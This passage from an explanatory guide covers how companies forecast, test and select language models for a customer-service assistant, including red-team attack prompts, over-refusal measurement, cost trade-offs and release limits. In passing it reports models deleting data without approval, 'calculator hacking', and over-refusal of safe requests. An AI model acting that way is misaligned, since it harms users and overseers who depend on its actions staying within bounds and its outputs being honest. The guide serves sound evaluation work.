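Williams and colleagues tried a third option, using another model to simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could be given the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none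 of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

That is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, and the team had adjusted the prompts for both over eight rounds. OpenAI later repeated the exercise for a later model, with a newer judge, and the simulated version won 42% of the time (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Looking realistic to a judge is also only indirect evidence that the defect rates will be right.

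The same system card has more direct evidence. The simulation predicted that in coding work GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use of Sol. Part of the replayed work came from an earlier version of Sol, which made the forecast easier.

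A customer-service product may need less elaborate simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents in simulated conversations. Tools that would normally read or change a customer's records instead return invented results in the correct format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration. Nubank still tests its agents on real customers before deciding what to deploy, and uses simulation to improve candidates rather than to reproduce production exactly.

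### Using other people's conversations

A company launching its first assistant has no old conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues tested whether it could use WildChat instead, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations that Yu and colleagues used to estimate exposure. They had GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 WildChat conversations.

Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from OpenAI's recent data, but still useful. They were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for the recent data. WildChat forecasts of which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

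The results depend on how closely the old conversations resemble those in the new product. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most connected with tools and long tasks. That multiple may exaggerate the problem, because ratios become very large when one rate is close to zero, but the difference between the old conversations and the new use is a plausible cause. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages. In 3% of them, the user only said hello. WildChat would be a poor substitute for a broadband company's conversations about contracts, bills and routers.

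Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response contained any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. This is encouraging for comparisons between companies, but both rankings come from tests, so their agreement doesn't show that either matches production. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mainly reflect how good the models are in general. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, produced almost the same ranking, but it is also from OpenAI and could share the bias.

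### Forecasting rare defects

Replaying ordinary conversations reveals a defect only if it is common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI says its own experiments can detect defects only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Most companies have far fewer conversations than OpenAI. Suppose the broadband company replays 5,000 and finds five instances of one kind of defect. Its estimate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.23%. If it compared two models on so few defects, it could easily pick the wrong one. At GPT-5.4's rate for hate in production, 39 per 100,000, it would expect about two hateful replies in the 5,000 conversations. By replaying old conversations, the company could learn a lot about unsupported statements,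 which are common, but almost nothing about hate.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately include more risky conversations and then correct for having done so. Say the company has 40,000 old conversations, of which 1,000 are about cancellation. A random sample of 2,000 would include only about 50 of those. The company could instead replay all 1,000 and add a random 1,000 from the other 39,000. If the candidate gives 40 defective replies in the first group and two in the second, the estimated rate for the whole collection is:

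(1,000 × 4% + 39,000 × 0.2%) ÷ 40,000 = about 0.3%

Dividing 42 defects by 2,000 responses would give 2.1%, which is seven times too high. The company now has a good estimate for cancellation, but the estimate for everything else is still very uncertain because it depends on scaling up two defects in the second group to 78 in the full collection.

This approach works only if the company knows which conversations are risky. To find new kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI uses software to search the replayed responses. Williams and colleagues report that the search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. They treat this as limited evidence because it is a single example, the behaviour was fairly common, and they ran the search after the release. Companies still need tests designed to provoke rare and severe defects.

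### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would break the company's harassment policy before any other safeguards acted on them. OpenAI described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It also suspected that removing personal details from old conversations was causing responses to be wrongly flagged as containing fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than for another. A broadband company that deleted names and account numbers before replaying its conversations would need to check for the same effect.

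By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it had changed the simulation too much to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what had happened. The change also means that the harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, 8.6 per 100,000 responses, can't be compared with the 56 in the GPT-5.5 card. A company that wants to learn from its forecasts has to keep the old procedure running long enough to check them.

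The two kinds of test in the GPT-5.6 card also gave opposite results for sexual content. Simulation predicted that it would be 40% more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. On the Challenging Prompts, Sol did slightly better, giving unsafe responses to 5.2% of the sexual prompts compared with 5.6% for GPT-5.5. The predicted rise could be a false alarm, because OpenAI used a 10% significance level and didn't correct for testing many categories. The difference on the Challenging Prompts is also small enough to be due to chance.

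In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The card still includes results from the Challenging Prompts, with a warning that their error rates do not represent average production traffic.

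## Testing a shortlist and making the decision

OpenAI's forecasts cover ChatGPT and coding work, so the broadband company can't use them to choose a model for its assistant and needs to run its own tests. Microsoft divides this work into three stages: comparing base models, evaluating the application before release, and monitoring it afterwards. In that scheme, developers choose a model before they build the application. A company that follows it literally will test only one model in its product and won't find out whether another would have done better there. Documents, tools and filters can change the ranking, so it is safer to take two or three candidates into the second stage.

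Singapore's government has published unusually detailed advice on that stage. In 2025, Goh and colleagues described how GovTech, the government's technology agency, tests its own chatbots. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the country's digital industries, followed with voluntary guidelines for companies. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) draws on tests by more than 30 companies.

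### Listing uses and harms

The first task is to write down what the assistant is for and what could go wrong. Goh and colleagues suggest starting from an existing list of AI risks and asking how each would appear in this application and whether it would matter. A maker of aircraft parts may not worry about hateful content, but a wrong technical answer could be dangerous. Hateful remarks matter more for a virtual companion, which can get some facts wrong but could hurt a user who is emotionally attached to it. Legal, product, technical and compliance staff should all check the list.

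GovTech's list has three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Why GovTech tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable content | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm, other misconduct | It can distress users or damage the agency's reputation |
| Specialised advice | Legal, financial and medical matters | People may act on unqualified advice because a government chatbot gave it |
| Political content | Domestic politics, geopolitics, policies on race and religion | The public service has to be seen as neutral |

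GovTech splits a category only if the parts call for different responses. For example, it splits hateful content into two levels because a product might warn a user who makes a discriminatory remark but immediately ban one who calls for violence. Separating the three kinds of advice lets a team skip tests that don't apply to its product, so a biology tutor doesn't have to refuse medical questions.

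The broadband company couldn't copy this list because GovTech's definition of legal content includes text about rights and procedures, which covers most questions about leaving a contract. A government chatbot may be right to decline those questions, but the broadband assistant exists partly to answer them. The company's own list would start with unsupported statements about contracts, followed by disclosing another person's details and cancelling a contract without authority, with hateful content lower down.

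Overlooking a use of the product can invalidate the later steps of the selection. If the company finds from call records that one customer in ten writes in Polish, or if managers decide that the assistant should cancel contracts as well as explain them, the company should go back to its full set of candidate models.

### Screening the candidates

Published results can then shorten the list of candidates. In the company's original table, Model C matches or beats Model B in every row, so if there is money to test only two models, Model B is the one to leave out. This is a choice about where to direct testing effort, since the gap in unsupported statements (7% for Model C and 8% for Model B) is far too small to show that Model B is worse.

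The company can also drop a model that does very badly on a harm near the top of its list. The company should bring it back if the bad result came from an older version of the model, or from a scoring rule that counts harmless answers as failures.

### Building the test

Goh and colleagues say each test prompt should clearly target one risk. "How to beat someone" is a poor test of violence because it could be about winning a race. The same intent should be phrased as a task, a question and a statement, since a model may refuse one and answer another. Prompts should also use the language of the people who will use the product, which in Singapore includes Singlish, the local form of English. They should range from blunt requests to disguised ones.

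GovTech tried this on two public-facing chatbots that were about to launch. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and put them into attack templates to make 33,600 harder ones. That is 21 for every basic prompt, so the harder set provides much less independent evidence than 33,600 separately written prompts would.

The testers sent each prompt to the whole application and looked only at what came back, as a user would. This suits a comparison of models because the company can swap candidates behind the same interface and change only the system prompt. If the team wrote its instructions while working with Model A, they may suit Model A best, so each candidate should get the same amount of tuning, on questions that are not in the final test.

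GovTech's prompts are attacks, and Goh and colleagues describe the result as a rough assessment of how well an application resists simple or common attacks. Most of the broadband company's customers will never attack its application, so the company also needs a second set of prompts, made from ordinary questions in its call records. Microsoft has let customers compare models on their own data since 2024, and recommends doing so after using public benchmarks to shorten the list of models.

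IMDA suggests using at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of this size are large enough to reveal common failures but too small to separate close candidates or show that a failure is rare. By the rule of three, a model with no defects in 50 responses could still have a true defect rate of 6%, and one with none in 200 could have a rate of 1.5%.

The case studies in IMDA's guidelines show how testers have built larger test sets. For Synapxe, Singapore's health technology agency, testers ran about 500 benchmark cases and 700 adversarial prompts on a public health chatbot and concluded that synthetic prompts alone were not enough. For Fourtitude, which supplies customer-service chatbots in Southeast Asia, testers turned 68 questions about sensitive local subjects into 680 adversarial prompts and combined them with ten attack techniques. For CheckMate,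 a fact-checking service on WhatsApp, testers used public benchmarks for a quick first look, then added 386 human-written prompts, with tricks such as doctored content.

If the candidates rank differently in the assembled product than in the published results, the company should go by its own test, provided the gap is larger than chance or grading errors would explain.

### Reading the answers

General safety classifiers often miss rules specific to one application. Goh and colleagues therefore use refusal as a proxy for safety under these rules, and found that a language model was the best tool for recognising refusals in both of their chatbots. Counting refusals works for requests that the assistant should decline. On ordinary questions about bills, it would give the least helpful model the best score, so the grader has to compare each answer with the contract or the help pages.

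Suppose the broadband company asks Models A and C the same 800 customer questions. At two minutes an answer, staff could read all 1,600 answers in about 53 hours, and the company would not have to correct for a model grader's mistakes. They find 24 unsupported statements from Model A and 40 from Model C. The company should check what caused these errors before it chooses a model. If 20 of Model C's errors came from misreading one badly laid-out price table, rewriting the table might leave Model C with fewer errors than Model A. The company would have to run both models again to be sure.

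Reading the failed cases can also show that the test is at fault. IMDA gives the example of an application that scores very badly because the grader is faulty. The successes need some checking too, since an assistant can retrieve the wrong documents and still answer correctly, but may answer wrongly next time.

GovTech published no scores for its two chatbots. Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early enough for the developers to deal with them before launch, and that people who had worried about the chatbots became more confident in them. The pilot is good evidence that a government team can run such a test and find problems to fix. It didn't compare candidate models, and greater confidence doesn't show that the chatbots caused less harm.

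Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect score does not imply zero risk, because models answer differently from one try to the next, graders make mistakes, and new attacks appear. They also warn that a poor score doesn't by itself make an application unfit for release, since measures outside the model, such as a login, can make attacks less likely. Such measures help only with the failures they address. A login may deter a prankster, but it won't stop the assistant from inventing a cancellation term for an honest customer. A company that releases an assistant despite a poor score should be able to name the measure that deals with each serious failure, and should have tested it.

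### Bringing in an outside tester

A company without the staff for this can hire a specialist. In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, began a pilot that paired companies that had built applications with firms that test them. Under the rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or meant to go live, and an outside party had to test the application itself as well as any model inside it. The pilot covered 17 applications and 16 testing firms. The foundation reports that almost all the applications were already in production, though mostly with people checking their work. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how well tests before release predict how an unsupervised assistant will behave.

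A permanent programme followed in July 2025, and by May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors. AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026) describes the latest 13. One of the 30 is a retail chatbot that answers only from a company's approved list of questions and answers, which is close to what the broadband company wants. These case studies are useful for their methods, but they don't provide a ranking, because the testers designed their tests around individual applications. IMDA lists comparable scores as future work.

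Singapore has also started to standardise the testers and their methods. According to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), it put forward an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, in April 2026 and announced an accreditation scheme for testing firms a month later. Accreditation concerns the firm's competence. It doesn't guarantee that a tested system is safe, and an assessment doesn't cover changes made afterwards, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The company that buys the test remains responsible for accepting the risk.

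### Measuring over-refusal

A safety score doesn't measure usefulness, as Goh and colleagues point out, so the defect rate has to be paired with a measure of usefulness. Over-refusal happens when a model reacts to the wording of a request rather than its meaning. For example, a model that has learned to associate "explode" with harm may refuse to help someone who asks how to make his wife "explode with laughter", a request from XSTest, one of the five tests in HELM Safety.

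Measured rates vary widely between models. In Microsoft's 2024 tests, for example, Phi-3-small refused eleven times as many safe prompts as Llama 3 8B. A company's own instructions can also change the rate.

Public tests can mislead a company with a narrow product. IMDA notes that an application may rightly decline XSTest's prompts because they are outside its subject. A broadband assistant, for example, can reasonably refuse to help with jokes. The company should write its own safe prompts that closely resemble forbidden ones. A customer might ask how to close her late husband's account, which resembles a request to cancel an estranged partner's contract but deserves a helpful answer.

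### Weighing defects against refusals

When one candidate has fewer defects and the other has fewer over-refusals, the company can compare what each kind of failure costs. A hypothetical American travel company, with new rates for Models A and B, has 1,000,000 conversations. Of these, 10,000 are risky, meaning that a wrong answer, such as one about a refund, could cost somebody money. The other 990,000 are safe. A defect costs $50 on average, and an over-refusal costs $0.50 because some customers phone instead.

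| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in risky conversations | 2% of 10,000 = 200 | 1% of 10,000 = 100 |
| Cost of defects | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Over-refusals in safe conversations | 1% of 990,000 = 9,900 | 4% of 990,000 = 39,600 |
| Cost of over-refusals | $4,950 | $19,800 |
| Total | $14,950 | $24,800 |

Model B has half the defect rate and costs $9,850 more. It prevents 100 defects but adds 29,700 over-refusals, which is 297 for each defect prevented. Model B is therefore cheaper only if a defect costs more than 297 times as much as an over-refusal:

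break-even cost of a defect = 29,700 × $0.50 ÷ 100 = $148.50

The result depends on the share of risky conversations. If that share were 3% instead of 1%, Model A would cost $34,850 and Model B $34,400, so Model B would be cheaper even at $50 per defect.

The choice is even more sensitive to which prompts the company used to measure over-refusal. The table applies the over-refusal rates to every safe conversation. If the company measured them on prompts that merely sound dangerous, and only 5% of safe conversations are like that, the rates need to be weighted by that share, just as defect rates need to be weighted by exposure. Over-refusals then fall to 495 for Model A and 1,980 for Model B. The totals become about $10,250 and $5,990, so Model B is clearly the better choice. Model A would be better only if a defect cost less than about $7.43.

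Before rejecting Model B, the company should also try to make it less cautious. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, changing the style of the system prompt changed the refusal rate for safe requests by about 3 percentage points, as much as the gap between these two models. Looser instructions could remove much of Model B's disadvantage, but they might also raise its defect rate, so the company would need to measure both rates again.

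### Who pays for a wrong answer

A defect can make a company legally liable, as it did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. A man had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that said Air Canada did not give the discount after travel. The airline refused to refund him.

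Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal disagreed and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

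The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum is small, but the reasoning fits the broadband company closely. A correct help page would not necessarily protect the company if its assistant contradicted the page. It also wouldn't help to say that the supplier's model had the lowest defect rate on a public benchmark, because the customer relied on a particular answer about a particular contract. Records of testing might help show reasonable care, but the tribunal didn't have to decide how much testing would be enough, since Air Canada told it nothing about how the chatbot worked.

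A later American case, with different facts, had the opposite outcome. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host faced accusations of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The ruling offers little reassurance to a company whose customers have good reason to believe what its assistant says about the company's terms.

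A few payments like Air Canada's could change the travel company's choice. If one defect in three cost that much, the average cost per defect would exceed $148.50 and Model B would be cheaper.

### When a fixed limit is better

Instead of adding up costs, a company can set a maximum defect rate and reject any model that exceeds it. With a limit of 1.5% in risky conversations, the travel company would reject Model A and accept Model B, whatever the over-refusals cost. It would in effect pay $148.50 in over-refusals to prevent each defect, which is too much when the defect is a wrong statement about a $60 refund.

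The case for a limit is stronger if the harm is severe or can't be undone. The broadband assistant could cause such harm by answering the customer who asked where his former partner now lives. If the partner had fled from violence, no payment would make up for disclosing the address. The company would also struggle to put a price on the disclosure, and whatever price it chose, small conveniences for enough other customers would outweigh the partner's safety in the calculation.

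A limit can also rule out every candidate, whereas comparing total costs always produces a winner, even if all the candidates are very poor.

IMDA recommends such limits, which it calls hard gates, for severe or irreversible harm. It accepts no failures on the benchmark for content that breaks the law or for subjects such as self-harm. For other risks it suggests comparisons, for example with an earlier version, the base model, or the people who used to do the work. If the broadband company's call-centre staff misstate contract terms in 4% of calls, an assistant that does so in 3% of answers is an improvement.

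By default, GovTech's testing service, Litmus, requires at least 95% of responses to be safe. An application could therefore give 80 unsafe responses to its 1,600 prompts and still pass. The overall score doesn't distinguish mildly embarrassing responses from dangerous ones, so a single failure on a high-stakes subject requires investigation whatever the score.

A limit of zero defects is easy to meet if the test is short. An assistant that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing a test of 100 prompts, but only a 37% chance of passing a test of 1,000. The company should fix the number of prompts along with the limit, and compare the limit with the top of the plausible range for the true defect rate rather than with the measured rate. Ten defects in 1,000 responses is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.7%, so this result wouldn't establish that a model meets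 a 1.5% limit. Twenty defects in 2,000 responses would establish it, because the larger sample narrows the plausible range.

Limits on defects also don't discourage over-refusal. A sensible compromise is to set fixed limits for the few harms that can't be undone, and then choose by cost among the candidates that pass.

The company should write all its limits down before testing. IMDA argues that this forces people to think about what they would accept and stops them from changing the limits later to suit the results. It allows changes afterwards if the company documents the evidence for them, but a launch deadline is not evidence. Tests might reveal worse harms than expected, which would be a reason to tighten a limit, or a new safeguard might justify relaxing one.

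### Releasing, monitoring and retesting

A candidate that passes still hasn't been tested with real customers. The broadband company could begin by sending a random 5% of conversations to the new assistant, about 2,000 a month, while the rest go to the existing service. Choosing the conversations at random makes the two groups comparable, so an outage would affect both. If the company still has two good candidates, it can split the 5% between them.

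The company should decide in advance what would stop the release. Staff might read 500 random answers a month and pause the release if more than 25 contain an unsupported statement. This rule would cause a false alarm in less than 1% of months if the true rate is still the 3% measured in the test, and it would catch a rise to 8% about 99% of the time.

The company will learn much less about rare harms from a small release. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of appearing in the first 2,000, but it would happen about four times a month once the assistant handled all 40,000. So the company can't treat a first month without serious failures as evidence that its worst risks are under control. It also needs a way for customers and staff to report bad answers, and someone with the authority to switch the assistant off.

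The original test results may not hold after later changes. IMDA advises repeating the same tests after a significant change, such as a new model or system prompt, and warns that fixing one kind of failure may cause another. For example, a stricter filter will probably block more good answers, so the company should measure over-refusal again as well as defects. IMDA also recommends periodic checks with a smaller set of prompts even when nothing has changed, and more frequent checks where information, such as clinical guidance, goes out of date quickly.

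Repeating the same tests makes the results comparable, but a team that keeps adjusting its instructions until the assistant passes the same 800 questions will end up with instructions fitted to those questions. The company should keep some questions back, use them only for release decisions, and replace them from time to time.

A new version of the chosen model should pass the same test before it replaces the old one. If the supplier withdraws the old version, the rejected candidate is worth retesting too, because the original comparison was with a model that is no longer available.

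### A decision record

Finally, the company should write down what it decided and why. "Model A is the safest model" would claim more than any of its tests could show. Here is an invented record for the broadband assistant that keeps to the evidence:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use the September version of Model A for 5% of website conversations, chosen at random. |
| Alternatives | Model C, with the same help pages and filter and equal time spent on its instructions. We did not test Model B in the assistant. |
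| Main test | 800 questions from last year's call records. Staff read every answer without knowing which model wrote it. |
| Unsupported statements | Model A 24 (3%), Model C 40 (5%). The 95% interval for the gap is 0.6 to 3.4 points. We found no single cause that would explain the gap. |
| Over-refusals | Model A 24 (3%), Model C 16 (2%). At £5 per unsupported statement, Model A costs less unless an over-refusal costs more than £10. |
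| Limit on unsupported statements, set before testing | The true rate must be below 5% with 95% confidence. Model A passes (upper bound 4.2%). Model C does not (6.5%). |
| Limit on disclosing another person's details, set before testing | No failures in 600 attempts. Both models pass. The true rate on such attempts could still be 0.5%, so the assistant has no access to other customers' accounts. |
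| Not tested | Long conversations, languages other than English, questions during a major outage. |
| Pause if | More than 25 of 500 sampled answers in a month contain an unsupported statement, or the assistant discloses anyone's details once. |
| Retest if | The model, instructions, filter, tools or contract terms change, and in any case after six months. |
| Risk accepted by | The head of customer service, for the 5% release only. |
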